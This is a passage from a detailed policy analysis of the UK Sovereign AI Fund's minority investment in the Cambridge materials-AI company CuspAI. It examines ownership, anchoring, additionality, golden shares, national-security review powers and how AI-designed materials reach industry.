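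The government has since moved in this direction. On 31 August 2026 it opened the first four competitions in the procurement scheme, covering NHS productivity, cheaper computing, AI for defence, and the security of AI agents (HM Treasury, *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, 2026). The scheme can pay companies upfront, which helps those without the cash reserves that public buyers often expect.

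The first two contracts, announced on 2 December, use less than 3% of the enlarged budget. Arondite's £3.1 million contract is to help the armed forces switch between different suppliers' AI models without replacing the underlying systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026). This addresses the dependence that worries ai@cam. Doubleword has 18 months to give the government access to openly available models on British computers, and aims to halve the cost of running them. Both companies will do all the development in Britain.

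The scheme pays companies to develop and test technology but does not guarantee that any department will buy the finished product. The government has gone further for chips, where its £400 million includes a £150 million advance market commitment, a promise to buy a product if someone makes it.

Defence is already a much larger customer. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes a £900 million arrangement for buying military AI from 26 suppliers. Arondite already had a Royal Navy contract worth several million pounds, so the scheme probably matters more to Doubleword.

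This does little for CuspAI, because none of the four competitions was about materials and the government buys few industrial materials directly. CuspAI's best-known customers, Meta, Hyundai, ASML and Kemira, are all foreign, so it fits ai@cam's description of a British company growing for overseas buyers. Ordinary procurement could not easily change that. A promise to buy a PFAS filter or a cheaper material for carbon capture might help, but the government has not made one. Singapore has come closer, through its public research agency's partnership with CuspAI.

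### What a larger cheque would have bought

The fund probably owns about 1% of CuspAI or less. The table shows how much of the company larger investments would have bought in July, using the exchange rate in press reports and assuming the $2.6 billion valuation included the new cash.

| Investment | Part of the round | Stake in CuspAI | Part of the fund's original £500m |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10m | 3% | 0.5% | 2% |
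| £50m | 15% | 2.6% | 10% |
| £100m | 30% | 5.2% | 20% |
| £330m | 100% | 17.3% | 66% |

Even the largest of these would not have given the government control. Under UK company law, a shareholder needs more than 25% of the votes to block major decisions such as changing the company's constitution. A stake that size would have cost about £477 million, nearly all of the original fund, and CuspAI didn't sell that many shares in the round. A 5% stake, costing about £95 million, would have given the government the limited power to demand a shareholders' meeting.

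With an investment of £50 million or £100 million, the government might have negotiated for more, such as a seat on the board or a promise about where research would take place. The public would also have earned five or ten times as much as from £10 million if CuspAI did well, and lost proportionally more if it failed. But CuspAI probably would not have had much more to spend, because private investors were already so keen that a larger public investment might have replaced their money. With £100 million, the fund could instead have made ten investments of £10 million in younger companies.

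Investing earlier would have bought the government a larger stake for its money. If the reported $520 million valuation of the Series A is right, £10 million would have bought about 2.6% of CuspAI in September 2025. After dilution in the next round, the government would still have owned about 2.2%, a stake that would have cost £41 million in July. But the fund did not yet exist at the time of the Series A.

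## The case that a small stake in a foreign-funded company is not sovereignty

Some critics think "sovereign" is the wrong word for a deal like this because it gives Britain a financial interest, not control. A larger or earlier investment would not satisfy them. The British state owns very little of CuspAI, American firms led the round, and the government has announced nothing that would stop the company from moving abroad or being sold.

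Tom Darling made the general argument in the New Statesman two weeks before the CuspAI deal. He runs The New Contract, which campaigns for a fair transition to AI in the UK. His article, *Who owns the future?* (Darling, 2026), starts from an aim the government shares, to make Britain less dependent on American technology companies. If a state-supported company has an American owner, the owner can move it or sell it to one of the large American technology companies. The state could try to prevent this by contract, but Darling reports that it attached no conditions and is therefore "helpless". That is too strong, because the government has legal powers over some foreign takeovers, but it has these powers whether or not it owns shares.

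### The freedom-of-information finding

Darling reports that "more than one in three" of the companies backed by the Sovereign AI Fund were US-owned, based on the government's replies to freedom-of-information requests by The New Contract. The exact figure was probably four out of nine, because by early July the fund had bought shares in three companies and given computing time to six others, and four is the only whole number between a third and a half of nine.

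Darling later repeated the finding in a slightly different form, writing in openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI* that more than a third of the *funding* went to companies ultimately owned in the US. The original version is safer because the fund does not publish individual sums, and four companies out of nine could have received most of the money or hardly any of it. The two articles are not independent evidence, since Darling wrote both and relied on the same requests.

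Neither article names the companies, but Isomorphic Labs is very likely one of them. Bloomberg Government's *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs Nets $2.1 Billion For AI Drug Design* (2026) presents it as belonging to Alphabet, Google's parent, while the UK government introduced it as founded and headquartered in London. Both descriptions are fair, since a London-based company can have an American parent.

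At least one of the four must have received computing time but no equity investment, because the fund had bought shares in only three companies. The lack of conditions matters more in that case, since the public would still own its shares in a company that left but cannot get used computing time back. The fund has some protection, because the law firm Mishcon de Reya counts five companies that gave the fund a right of first refusal.

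"US-owned" is also ambiguous. It could mean that a company belongs to a giant like Alphabet, or that its British founders set up a Delaware holding company because American investors often prefer one. A Delaware holding company is a much smaller threat to British control, and lawyers can often replace it with a UK one at the fund's expense.

### How British CuspAI is

CuspAI was not one of the nine companies, and there is no public sign that it has an American parent. But ownership is only one way a company can belong to a country. Its place of registration determines which company law applies. Its shareholders receive the profits, and whoever has the votes can choose the directors and approve a sale. The location of its staff, data and computers affects where the jobs and skills are, and which governments could interrupt the work.

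CuspAI looks British by registration, with a company on the UK register and headquarters in Cambridge. The Cambridge company is probably the group's parent, though a business with offices in this many countries could be organised differently. Latham & Watkins advised the lead investors from its London office, which is weak evidence for a British parent.

Ownership is harder to estimate. A round led by American investors doesn't make a company American, because the investors buy only part of it. The table estimates the share of CuspAI that investors of all nationalities have bought. It assumes that both known valuations include the new cash and that the seed round sold 20% of the company, which would be fairly normal.

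| Round | Part of the company sold | What that part became after the Series B |
|---|---|---|
| Seed, $30m | 20% (assumed) | 13.4% |
| Series A, $100m | 19.2% | 15.9% |
| Series B, $450m | 17.3% | 17.3% |
| Total | | 46.6% |

On these figures, the founders and staff still own slightly more than half of CuspAI. American investors share the other 46.6% with Temasek, Hyundai, Samsung, the British and Dutch states and others, so the company is probably not American-owned. The estimate is rough because the Series A valuation comes from one unnamed person and CuspAI's fundraising total includes an unexplained $70 million to $90 million. If that money also came from selling shares, outside investors could own more than half.

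Shareholders usually have votes in proportion to their shares, but investors can negotiate for more power, such as a board seat or a right to veto a sale. In 2024 CuspAI's board had two founders and two venture investors, so neither group had a majority. Kleiner Perkins may have gained a seat since then. Sovereign AI did not announce a board seat or special voting right for the British government. Without either, a holding of about 1% would affect the outcome only in a very close vote.

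The critics' argument is strongest here because the fund has promised more than a financial interest. In its May strategy, Sovereign AI says that Britain will build sovereignty by having the capital, infrastructure and "strategic control" to turn its companies into global leaders. The government does not have strategic control of CuspAI. A majority of the shares would have cost more than £950 million at July's valuation, nearly twice the fund's original budget. Darling points out that some American politicians, including Senator Bernie Sanders, are discussing public stakes of up to 50% in the leading AI companies.

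CuspAI's staff are spread across at least six countries, and it is unclear how many work in each. Some of its most important data, the Cambridge Structural Database, is maintained in Britain. Its computing power comes at least partly from American companies. IO+'s *CuspAI raises $30 million; tackles climate crisis with AI-designed materials* reported at the time of the seed round that Meta would provide data and computing power, and Nvidia now supplies infrastructure for the Foundry. The computers could be in almost any country.

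The United States may therefore have more power over CuspAI through the company's suppliers than through its shareholders. Export controls on chips or rented computing, like those on Anthropic's models in June, could slow CuspAI's research even if every shareholder were British. Giving CuspAI time on Britain's public supercomputers would partly protect it, probably better than buying a few more shares would.

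### The Dutch claim to the same company

Invest-NL, which invests for the Dutch state, bought shares in the same round and also presented the purchase as good for its country. Invest-NL (2026) calls CuspAI "a European AI company" and says the investment fits its strategy of backing innovative technology, digital resilience and the national interest. It also wants to connect European technology with Dutch talent, universities and industry.

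Invest-NL says the investment supports the expansion of CuspAI's growing team at Lab42, a building in Amsterdam Science Park. It describes anchoring, meaning keeping knowledge, talent and applications closely connected to the Netherlands, as "an important part of the investment". Max Welling also said the money would help CuspAI expand there. The British fund did not name a British team or laboratory that would expand.

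Invest-NL has not said how much it paid, what percentage of CuspAI it owns or how many people work at Lab42. Nor has it said whether the company made any binding promise to stay in Amsterdam. The Dutch state may have negotiated better terms than the British one, or its press release may just be more specific.

Dutch institutions were presenting CuspAI as Dutch well before this. When it raised its seed round in 2024, the University of Amsterdam's *Science Park start-up raises $30 million to tackle climate change* (2024) presented it as an Amsterdam company in the headline, and IO+ called it "Amsterdam-based". These descriptions may have been based largely on Welling's post at the university, because CuspAI was still one of Lab42's newest residents in September 2025. That month, Amsterdam Science Park's *Deeptech milestone at Lab42* (2025) called it a "British-Dutch startup" and presented its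 Series A as a sign of Amsterdam's strength. Sovereign AI's announcement mentions the Netherlands only in Welling's biography.

Britain and the Netherlands can both rightly claim CuspAI as a national capability if that means skilled people and good research. A strong team in Amsterdam may well make the Cambridge team better. But the two countries are competing for the company's growth, since a new laboratory has to go in one place or the other, and two public shareholders that each want to anchor CuspAI at home will sometimes disagree. Their claims are incompatible if sovereignty means control, and probably neither is true in that sense.

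Unlike the Netherlands, Britain can apply British law to CuspAI because it is a British company. This is the main difference between the two countries' powers over the company, and it existed before Britain bought any shares. The comparison therefore considerably weakens the claim that the stake makes CuspAI sovereign, though the company may still be very valuable to Britain. The same problem applies to Isomorphic Labs, whose investors include Temasek and Abu Dhabi's MGX as well as the British fund.

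### The conditions critics want

Darling's openDemocracy article is mostly about Matt Clifford, whom it describes as the face of Britain's sovereign AI strategy. Clifford had taken a job at Anthropic and planned to remain chair of ARIA, the public agency for speculative research. Darling objected that an Anthropic executive would see confidential information about British companies that Anthropic might want to buy. After a backlash, Clifford agreed to leave ARIA, but he will stay as interim chair for six months.

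This is partly a complaint about lobbying and has no direct connection to CuspAI, but the risk of a takeover is real. Darling counts at least four startups that Anthropic bought in 2026, including the biotech company Coefficient Bio for a reported $400 million. At its July valuation, CuspAI would cost more than six times as much, which rules out most buyers but not the largest technology companies.

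Darling wants companies that receive public money to stay UK-owned and to keep the resulting data and intellectual property in Britain. Ministers or the competition regulator should also be willing to block the sale of a strategic company. But the Bennett School (2025) warns that Britain sidelines competition policy when intervention looks like a threat to foreign investment, which is a reason to doubt that they would.

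The government would have found it very hard to impose a condition on CuspAI's ownership. If the fund invested £10 million, other investors supplied about 97% of the round, and CuspAI could have refused the government's money more easily than accepted limits on who might buy its shares. Requiring the company to keep all its intellectual property in Britain might also be impractical, because foreign customers such as Hyundai and Kemira presumably expect rights to materials they have paid it to find.

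A promise to keep the headquarters or a certain amount of research in Cambridge would have been more realistic. According to the law firm Bristows, other national investment funds often ask companies to commit to keeping research in the country. Darling's finding about conditions predates the CuspAI deal, so the fund could have asked for such a promise, but it has not announced one.

### The government's replies

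Four weeks after Darling's first article, the UK government said that every startup the fund supports has "a meaningful presence here in the UK". A company can meet that standard by having founders or an operating headquarters in the country, so CuspAI qualifies, but a company wholly owned by Alphabet could too. Darling had asked who owns the companies and what stops them from leaving. The government instead addressed where they are now, so its statement and Darling's finding can both be true.

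In the House of Lords on 1 June, the Conservative peer Lord Ranger asked more directly what the government would do to keep companies headquartered in Britain once they needed larger sums. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, cited public computing, government procurement and AI growth zones, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). These measures answer his question, but only with incentives. Lloyd also pointed to the foreign investment coming into Britain, which is unlikely to reassure someone worried about losing companies to foreign investors.

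The government's more ambitious reply is that sovereignty means being able to choose, which does not require a country to own everything it uses. Lloyd told peers that the fund was not meant to achieve "total UK self-sufficiency", and defined sovereignty as having enough "capability, access and influence" to make technology serve British interests. Lord Vallance made a similar argument in October 2025 when he was asked specifically about UK-owned AI. He said that the government wanted resilience and strategic advantage "rather than simply self-reliance", according to Parallel Parliament.

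Stanford HAI, a university AI research institute, calls self-sufficiency in AI development practically impossible. It notes that some people use "sovereignty" to mean continued access to AI and more control over parts of the supply chain. Brookings (2026), an American think tank, likewise argues that no country can separate itself entirely from the international research, supply chains and data that AI depends on.

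This is a good answer to anyone who thinks only a wholly British company can contribute to sovereignty. It doesn't answer Darling, whose complaint is that the state gives companies money and gets no say in what happens to them. Darling agrees that Britain cannot act alone, and wants it to develop open models with Europe, Canada and other democracies.

CuspAI only partly meets Lloyd's definition. It adds to Britain's capability in materials research, but it was doing so before the government invested. Nothing in the fund's announcement gives British researchers or manufacturers special access to CuspAI's software or discoveries. Sovereign AI argues on its website that companies which build scientific tools "gain lasting influence over how discoveries are made and commercialised", but that influence would belong to CuspAI rather than the government.

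If Britain can be sovereign without owning AI companies, as the room-to-choose argument holds, the government needs another reason to buy shares in them. Kanishka Narayan gave one in March, in reply to an MP's question about the merits of equity stakes. He said the fund would invest in important AI companies, "anchoring them here to drive national advantage" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). This addresses Darling's objection, because a company that wants to stay doesn't need a contract to keep it in Britain. But it works only if the shares, or the help that comes with them, change what the company would otherwise have done.

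## Whether public money changes what the company does

Economists use the term "additionality" for what happens only because of public money. An investment is fully additional if the company would otherwise have raised nothing, and partly additional if it would have raised less or waited longer. If the company would have raised the same sum at the same time anyway, the public money replaces another investor's.

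The government also wants its investments to keep companies in Britain as they grow. An investment could do this even if the company didn't need the money.

### Would CuspAI have raised the money anyway?

CuspAI would very probably have raised money without the government's investment. Private investors had signed term sheets by mid-June, and Deutscher's report at the time mentions no British public fund.

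NEA led the round with Kleiner Perkins and published its reasons in *From Algorithms to Atoms, Part II* (Tretikov, Chopin and colleagues, 2026). NEA calls CuspAI one of its "highest-conviction follow-on investments" and cites the company's staff, data, progress with customers and business model, which needs little spending on buildings and equipment. It doesn't mention the Sovereign AI Fund. That is only weak evidence that the fund didn't influence NEA, because a lead investor has little reason to credit a minor one, but all of NEA's reasons would have applied without the British government.

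The other investors could also have replaced the public money easily. Latham & Watkins list 16 investors besides the Sovereign AI Fund. If the fund invested £10 million, the others could have covered it by adding £625,000 each.

The timing leaves the question partly open. The Sovereign AI Fund had been open for two months by mid-June and may already have been talking to CuspAI. Signed term sheets sometimes fall through, and the government's interest could have reassured a hesitant investor. But none of the investors has said its decision depended on the fund.

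If CuspAI plans to spend the round over three years, the £10 million would pay for only about one extra month, even if it came on top of everything the company would otherwise have raised.

### Help besides money

A small investment can still matter if it comes with something that private investors can't supply. Besides money, the Sovereign AI Fund offers its endorsement, introductions, computing time and visas, but only the endorsement is publicly documented for CuspAI. An endorsement helps most when investors know little about a company. By July, CuspAI already had Temasek and NEA as shareholders and Geoffrey Hinton as an adviser, so the deal may have done more for the fund's reputation than for CuspAI's. The government's backing could still reassure cautious customers or help CuspAI get a permit or an export licence.

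Faster visas could also bring a few researchers to Cambridge who would otherwise have joined an office abroad. That would change what the company does, but only slightly, and the change would be hard to detect from outside.

### What research on government venture capital has found

The most relevant research compares companies that received some public venture capital with companies that received none. *The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (Brander, Du and Hellmann, 2010) covers 21,852 companies in 25 countries that first raised venture capital between 2000 and 2008, about 9% of which had money from a government-sponsored investor. The researchers counted a company as successful if it had listed on a stock market or another company had bought it. By this measure, 18.9% of the companies with some public money succeeded, compared with 15.3% of those with only private money.

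The size of the public share made a large difference. After adjusting for country, industry, starting year and some features of the investors, Brander and colleagues found that:

- companies with less than half of their venture capital from public sources did better than those with none
- companies with at least half, but not all, from public sources did worse
- companies with only public money did about as well as those with only private money.

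Of the publicly backed companies, 81% had public money in their first round, which suggests that governments were not simply joining companies that were already succeeding. The benefit of a small public share also remained when the researchers looked only at first rounds. To help separate the effect of the money from the skill of choosing well, they used the amount of public venture capital available in each country and year to predict which companies would receive it. That amount should not depend on how promising any one company is. The pattern held in this test too, although the researchers caution that they had no natural experiment.

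The study found a benefit from small public shares only when governments supported privately owned venture funds, for example with matching money or tax credits. Small shares held by government-owned funds had no significant effect. The public share of the CuspAI round was very small, at 3%, but the Sovereign AI Fund invests through a company that the government controls, so it belongs with the government-owned funds. It also joined CuspAI in a later round, whereas most of the public investors in the study invested from the first round.

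In a revised version of the study, *The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital*, Brander, Du and Hellmann (2015) found that companies with both public and private backers raised more money than those with private backers alone. They attribute most of these companies' extra success to the additional money. They also found more venture capital per company in markets with more public funding, which suggests that public money mostly adds to private money. If additional money is the main reason mixed funding helps, the effect on CuspAI should be close to zero, because the fund apparently added little or nothing to what the company could raise.

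*Government Sponsored versus Private Venture Capital* (Brander, Egan and Hellmann, 2008), an earlier study of Canada, was less favourable. It found suggestive evidence that public investors displaced private ones and gave companies less useful help. Public money is unusually common in Canada, where more than half of the companies in the 2010 study had some. A few million pounds in a $450 million round does not pose a serious risk of displacement on that scale.

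### Why public programmes fail

Josh Lerner, an economist at Harvard Business School, wrote the best-known critique of government venture capital, *Boulevard of Broken Dreams* (2009). He gives two main reasons for failure: officials may not understand the business well enough to choose or manage investments, and well-connected people may capture the money. Governments also design programmes badly, for example by making them too small to matter or so large that they drive private investors away. Lerner doesn't oppose all public involvement, and recommends requiring private investors to put in money too, so that the market helps choose the companies.

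SSTI, an American organisation that promotes technology-based economic development, objected in a review that Lerner had generalised from a handful of anecdotes. Lerner later co-wrote a much broader study, *The Dance Between Government and Private Investors* (Bai, Bernstein and colleagues, 2021), which examined 755 national programmes in 66 countries. Of these programmes, 43% required companies to raise private money as well. Patenting rose after governments started such programmes, which is some evidence that they can work.

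The CuspAI deal avoids the first two problems fairly well, because experienced private investors chose the company and set the price. The warning about programmes too small to matter applies more to this deal.

Bai and colleagues also offer a simple model of which projects a government should fund. A venture capitalist cares only about financial returns, while a government also cares about benefits to everyone else, such as knowledge that other companies can use. In the model, private investors fund the most promising projects alone because those projects don't need public money. The government joins them in projects that are slightly less attractive financially but have wider benefits, and it funds some others by itself.

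In July 2026, CuspAI looks like one of the projects that are left to private investors in the model. A government might still buy shares in such a company, because officials can point to its later success even if public money contributed nothing. Bai and colleagues call this "trend-chasing" and argue that it does not explain the pattern across their 755 programmes, but it is a reasonable suspicion about an investment made this late. A defender of the deal could reply that the Sovereign AI Fund also has to earn a return, and that a few safer companies help balance its riskier ones.

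### Evidence from two British programmes

The closest British evidence comes from British Patient Capital, a £2.5 billion programme that the government launched in 2018. It mostly invests in private venture funds, which then choose the companies. The British Business Bank's *Interim Evaluation of British Patient Capital* (2023), led by the consultancy SQW, covered 38 of these funds and the 389 British companies they had backed.

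SQW interviewed fund managers, surveyed 48 of the companies and compared the programme's companies with similar ones that had raised other venture capital. It concluded that the investment was "partially additional". The investment mostly helped companies raise money sooner and, less often, raise more. Some would have raised nothing without it, and very few would have raised the same amount at the same time. A quarter of the surveyed companies said they would not have grown at all without the money.

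The survey answers are fairly weak evidence, because only about one company in eight took part and people find it hard to know what would have happened otherwise. The comparison with similar companies is better evidence. SQW estimated that the programme had created between 4,600 and 5,000 jobs, and the British Business Bank's *British Patient Capital Interim Evaluation report infographic* puts the average gain in a company's valuation at £60 million. Private investors put £4.9 billion into the same funds, five times as much as the programme had committed, but that figure includes money they would have invested anyway.

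The funds backed by British Patient Capital made deals averaging about £5 million, much smaller than CuspAI's Series B. The programme can also be a large early investor in a new venture fund, and several fund managers would have struggled to raise enough without it. SQW found that Britain's shortage of venture capital is worst from Series B onwards, which supports the government's general case for investing at this stage, but CuspAI had already overcome that shortage by attracting American money.

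The pandemic-era Future Fund was closer to a direct investment. From May 2020 it lent to young companies that could find at least as much from private investors, and most of the loans later turned into shares. The British Business Bank's *Future Fund Portfolio Overview* (2026) gives the position on 30 June 2026:

| Result | Number of investments | Original loans |
|---|---|---|
| Shares still held | 645 | £644m |
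| Company became insolvent | 408 | £340m |
| Sold for cash | 124 | £137m |
| Loan still outstanding | 20 | £16m |
| Total | 1,197 | £1,137m |

About a third of the Future Fund's investments have ended in insolvency. Young companies often fail, and many of these had to survive a pandemic first, so this rate doesn't mean that the programme failed. It also doesn't show that the programme made a difference, because the figures don't include an estimate of how many companies would have survived without it. CuspAI is far better funded than the typical Future Fund company, so it probably has a much lower risk of insolvency and needed help much less.

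The government's own reviewers have found it hard to establish additionality, meaning whether public money changes what a company does. In *Final report British Business Bank*, the Competition and Markets Authority's subsidy unit asked for more detail on how the bank tests for it. The Sovereign AI Fund will have the same problem. According to the parliamentary answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the government will judge the fund partly by whether its companies stay in Britain, so if CuspAI stays in Cambridge, that will count as a success even if the company never meant to leave. A fair evaluation would need to compare the fund's companies with similar ones that it considered but did not back.

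### DeepMind and Arm

The sales of DeepMind and Arm are the usual examples of what anchoring is meant to prevent. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. If the British government had owned 1%, it would have received about £4 million but almost certainly could not have stopped the sale. Investors in private companies usually sign a "drag-along" clause, which lets a specified majority force the other shareholders to sell on the same terms.

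Arm was much larger. The Japanese investor SoftBank bought it in September 2016 for £24.3 billion, so a 1% stake would have been worth about £243 million, nearly half of the Sovereign AI Fund's original budget. Arm was listed in London, and its shareholders had to approve the sale by at least 75% of the votes cast, measured by value. About 95% voted in favour. The government would have needed around £6 billion of shares to block the deal if everyone had voted.

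DeepMind and Arm also had different reasons to sell. DeepMind was young and had expensive research ahead of it, and Google could offer it money and computing power. A large enough British investor might have persuaded it to stay independent. Arm was already profitable, and SoftBank offered its shareholders 43% more than the market price, so more venture capital would not have changed their minds.

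CuspAI is more like DeepMind. The $450 million it has just raised should let it stay independent for some time, so the round as a whole may well help keep it in Britain. But private investors supplied nearly all of that money, and they will eventually want to sell their shares, on a stock market or to a larger company.

DeepMind's research stayed in London after the sale, apparently because the founders insisted on it. Sovereign AI lists AlphaFold, which DeepMind produced six years later, among technologies "built here". DeepMind still works closely with the British state. Fortune reports that under the partnership announced in December 2025, the government is exploring a Google tool for finding unknown security flaws. Britain kept the jobs and much of the expertise, but the profits and ultimate control of the technology went to California. Whether the sale was a failure of anchoring depends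 on which of these matters most.

Research on venture capital largely avoids the question of whether companies stay in the country, because it counts most takeovers as successes. The study by Brander and colleagues would have counted the sale of a company like DeepMind to Google as a success. Its finding that a little public money helps companies succeed is therefore not evidence that the money keeps them in the country.

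There is little direct evidence on whether public investment keeps companies in Britain. SQW's interviews and case studies suggested that British Patient Capital was helping companies to remain there "for the foreseeable future", but its summary gave no figure for this. The Future Fund, however, holds shares in companies registered in the United States, Singapore, Japan and Norway, including the American AI computing company CoreWeave. The British Business Bank explains that some holdings arise when a company is sold and its investors receive shares in the buyer, which is probably how the fund acquired its small stake in CoreWeave. In such cases, the public stake did not prevent the sale.

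### Golden shares

A government can have a veto over a company's decisions without owning much of it. A "golden share" is a share, often with a face value of £1, that gives its holder power over particular decisions. The British government has one in BAE Systems and another in Rolls-Royce. They protect rules in each company's constitution, including limits on how much any foreign investor can own. In 2025 the US government obtained a golden share in US Steel when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company. US Steel now needs the president's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or transfer production abroad.

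A golden share like the one in US Steel could have stopped Google or SoftBank from moving the headquarters, and a broader one could have stopped the sales. But a government has to be willing to use it. Britain gave up its golden share in the carmaker Jaguar in 1989 so that Ford could buy the company.

The government would have found it difficult to get a golden share in CuspAI, with a veto over who could buy the company. It acquired its golden shares in BAE and Rolls-Royce when it was privatising them and could set the terms itself. The American government got one in U.S. Steel when it had the power to block Nippon Steel's purchase of the company, which gave it leverage. The Sovereign AI Fund had no such power over CuspAI. Private investors hope to sell their shares one day, and a government veto over the most likely buyers would have made those shares less valuable. The fund also promises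 founders "market terms", which would not normally include a golden share.

### Promises in contracts

A contract could require less, such as keeping the headquarters or a certain number of researchers in Britain for some years. When SoftBank bought Arm, it promised to keep the headquarters in Cambridge and at least double the number of British staff within five years, and takeover rules for listed companies made these promises legally binding. They expired in September 2021. In March 2022, after another planned sale had collapsed, Arm announced that it would cut up to 15% of its workforce, mostly in Britain and the United States. Binding promises can work while they last, but a company may plan to cut jobs once they end.

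Those takeover rules would not normally apply to a private company like CuspAI, so the government would have to negotiate promises when it invests and decide what happens if CuspAI breaks them. Making the company repay £10 million if it left the UK would be simple, but that is only about 0.5% of CuspAI's July valuation, so a determined buyer would pay it. A right for British universities and manufacturers to keep using CuspAI's software after a move might be more useful, because it would protect some of what the country would otherwise lose.

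The government has the best chance of getting such promises when it offers something a company can't easily get elsewhere. A small startup might accept a five-year commitment in return for a million GPU hours, but CuspAI has less reason to because it can buy its own.

Sovereign AI did not announce a golden share in CuspAI or a promise by the company to stay in the UK. A golden share would normally appear in the company's articles of association, which are public.

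### The National Security and Investment Act

The government's strongest power over a sale of CuspAI comes from the National Security and Investment Act 2021. Since January 2022, the Act has let ministers review acquisitions that might threaten national security, attach conditions to them or block them. These powers apply whether or not the government owns shares in the company. In 2022 ministers ordered the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia to sell at least 86% of Newport Wafer Fab, a Welsh semiconductor factory it had already bought.

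In certain sensitive sectors, a buyer must get approval before its holding in a company rises above 25% of the shares or votes. A deal made without approval has no legal effect. AI and advanced materials are both among these sectors, but the 2021 rules define AI narrowly, as AI used for identifying or tracking people, objects or events, for advanced robotics, or for cyber security. Software that designs new materials does not clearly fit any of these categories.

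The definition of advanced materials fits CuspAI better. It includes semiconductors and certain alloys, composites, ceramics and polymers, and covers companies that develop or manufacture these materials. A full takeover of CuspAI would therefore probably need approval because of its materials work rather than its AI. The government consulted in 2025 on changing the definitions, including creating a separate category for semiconductors, so a buyer would have to check the current wording.

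The Series B probably did not require approval on these grounds. Its investors together bought at most about 17% of the company. Even if NEA had bought half of the Series A and half of the Series B, it would own about 17%, well below the threshold.

Ministers can also review deals that nobody has to report, including smaller shareholdings and sales of intellectual property. In July 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. This power could matter for CuspAI because a foreign company might want a particular material or the software behind it without buying the whole business.

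The Act would give ministers some power over sales like DeepMind's and Arm's if they happened today. It would clearly cover Arm because of the company's importance to computer chips. DeepMind is a less certain case, since in 2014 it was best known for software that learned to play Atari games, but ministers could still choose to review the sale. Before the Act, ministers used older powers to investigate Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm from SoftBank, although the British government owned no part of Arm. Nvidia gave up in February 2022, after competition authorities in several countries also objected.

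However, ministers can use the Act only to protect national security. They cannot block a sale just because Britain would lose jobs, tax revenue or a promising company. They are also generally less worried about American buyers than Chinese ones. If Google or Nvidia offered to buy CuspAI, ministers might be able to insist that work on sensitive semiconductor materials stayed in Britain, but they would find it much harder to justify the same condition for a team in Cambridge designing water filters.

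## Whether AI finds materials that industry can use

Keeping CuspAI in Britain is worth little unless its software leads to materials that somebody can make and sell. As of July 2026, the company had not announced any material in commercial use. This is unsurprising for a company founded in 2024, but it means investors have valued CuspAI mostly on what its method might do.

### From a request to a material

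The process starts with a customer's list of requirements. Kemira, for example, wanted a material that would capture three particular PFAS chemicals at less than one part per billion in water. The material also had to survive in water, be possible to make and be affordable, according to Kemira's *New AI-Designed Materials Show Promising Potential to Remove "Forever Chemicals"* (2026).

A generative model then proposes structures. For Kemira, these were metal–organic frameworks (MOFs), porous crystals in which organic molecules link clusters of metal atoms. *An open dataset of gas adsorption in deformable metal-organic frameworks* (Sriram, Brabson and colleagues, 2025) describes a MOF generator that CuspAI built. It picks the metal clusters, the linking molecules and the pattern in which they connect. Other software then assembles these parts into a full structure. The parts can be combined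 into hundreds of trillions of possible MOFs.

Next, a fast simulation removes most of the proposals. It uses a neural network trained on earlier physics calculations to predict a structure's energy and the forces on its atoms. Researchers then run the same kind of physics calculations, which are slower, on the remaining proposals. They usually use density functional theory (DFT), which approximates how a material's electrons behave. Finally, chemists try to make and test a few of the candidates that are left.

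The table shows how a project might go. The numbers are invented.

| Stage | Candidates in | Candidates out | Time for each | Time for the stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative model | – | 1,000,000 | 0.1 seconds | 28 hours on one chip |
| Learned simulation | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10 seconds | 28 hours on 100 chips |
| Physics calculation | 10,000 | 180 | 10 hours | 4 days on 1,000 processors |
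| Laboratory | 20 of the 180 | 4 | 2 weeks | 10 weeks for four chemists |
| Scale-up | 4 | 0 or 1 | 2 years or more | 2 years or more |

The example assumes that one proposal in 10,000 is good, and that each computer check passes 90% of the good candidates and 1% of the bad ones. After the learned simulation, 90 good candidates and about 10,000 bad ones remain. The physics calculation leaves 81 good and 100 bad, so a batch of 20 contains about nine good ones. Chemists might make four of those nine, which would match the success rate of Prein, O'Leary and colleagues (2025), who made 7 of the 16 materials they attempted in *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*.

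All the computing in this example takes about a week, so even infinitely fast computers would take only a week off a project of more than two years. AI can help more by choosing better candidates. If eight of the 20 worked instead of four, the company would have twice as many chances of finding one it could manufacture.

Synthesis is slow because knowing a material's structure doesn't tell chemists how to make it. There are often several possible routes to the same material, and what chemists know about them is scattered through the prose of many papers, as *From Knowledge to Action* (2026), a report on a materials science hackathon, explains. MOFs are particularly laborious to make. Chemists often have to make the linking molecule first, in several steps, and then try many concentrations and temperatures to get it to crystallize with the metal, according to *System of Agentic AI for the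 Discovery of Metal-Organic Frameworks* (2025).

Scaling up is harder still. A process that works for a gram in a flask may, when used to make tonnes, need expensive solvents or give an impure product, and a customer may want to see the material used for months before ordering any. Laboratory tests can also miss what matters in a working plant. Researchers mostly judge carbon-capture materials by how much carbon dioxide they eventually hold under steady conditions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking CO2 Adsorbents for Direct Air Capture with an Amine-Grafted Metal–Organic Framework* that these tests miss the effects of speed and humidity.

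### CuspAI's work on carbon capture

The best public evidence about CuspAI's science comes from its work on capturing carbon dioxide from the air, because outsiders can check the data. The evidence on water, cars and chips comes almost entirely from companies with a commercial interest.

The carbon-capture project began before CuspAI existed. *The Open DAC 2023 Dataset and Challenges for Sorbent Discovery* (Sriram, Choi and colleagues, 2023), from a project by Meta and the Georgia Institute of Technology, presents more than 38 million density functional theory (DFT) calculations on over 8,400 metal-organic frameworks (MOFs). It identifies many of the MOFs as promising, meaning that they bind carbon dioxide strongly (by more than 50 kilojoules per mole) and more strongly than they bind water, which would otherwise fill the pores.

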